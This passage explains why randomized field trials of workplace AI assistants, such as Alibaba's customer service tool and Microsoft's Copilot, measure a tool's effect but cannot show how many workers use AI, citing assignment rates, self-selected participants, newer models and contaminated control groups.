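In a field experiment, the experimenters decide how many workers get the tool. Alibaba gave its assistant to 49 percent of participants, and 82 percent of those used it, so about 40 percent of all participants used it. If Alibaba had given it to 80 percent, about 66 percent of all participants would probably have used it. Neither figure estimates how many customer service workers use AI elsewhere.

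A larger trial would measure an AI tool's effect more precisely, but it wouldn't show how many workers use AI. Even if researchers knew that an assistant makes customer service workers exactly 15 percent faster, they wouldn't know how many employers provide one, how many of those workers use it, or whether any accountants or nurses use AI at all. Estimating a national rate requires a sample that represents all workers, including those whose employers would never run a trial.

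The Copilot firms were large and had volunteered to test a new product. Each firm also picked its own participants, mostly early- or mid-career office workers, who may have been unusually keen on AI. But most firms kept their highest-priority staff out of the trial, because a lottery would have left half of them without a license. It's unclear whether weekly use would have been higher or lower among a random sample of the firms' employees.

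The tools have also changed since the Copilot, Alibaba and GitHub Copilot trials, which had all ended by late 2024. Today's models can carry out much longer tasks. The old results are still good evidence that many workers leave a new tool unused for weeks at a time, but the time savings may be very different now.

Repeating the trials is becoming harder because fewer people will accept being in the group without AI. Microsoft's developer trial ended early when some teams in that group asked for the assistant. Workers who do accept may still use another chatbot on their own. The trial then compares two AI tools instead of comparing work with and without AI.
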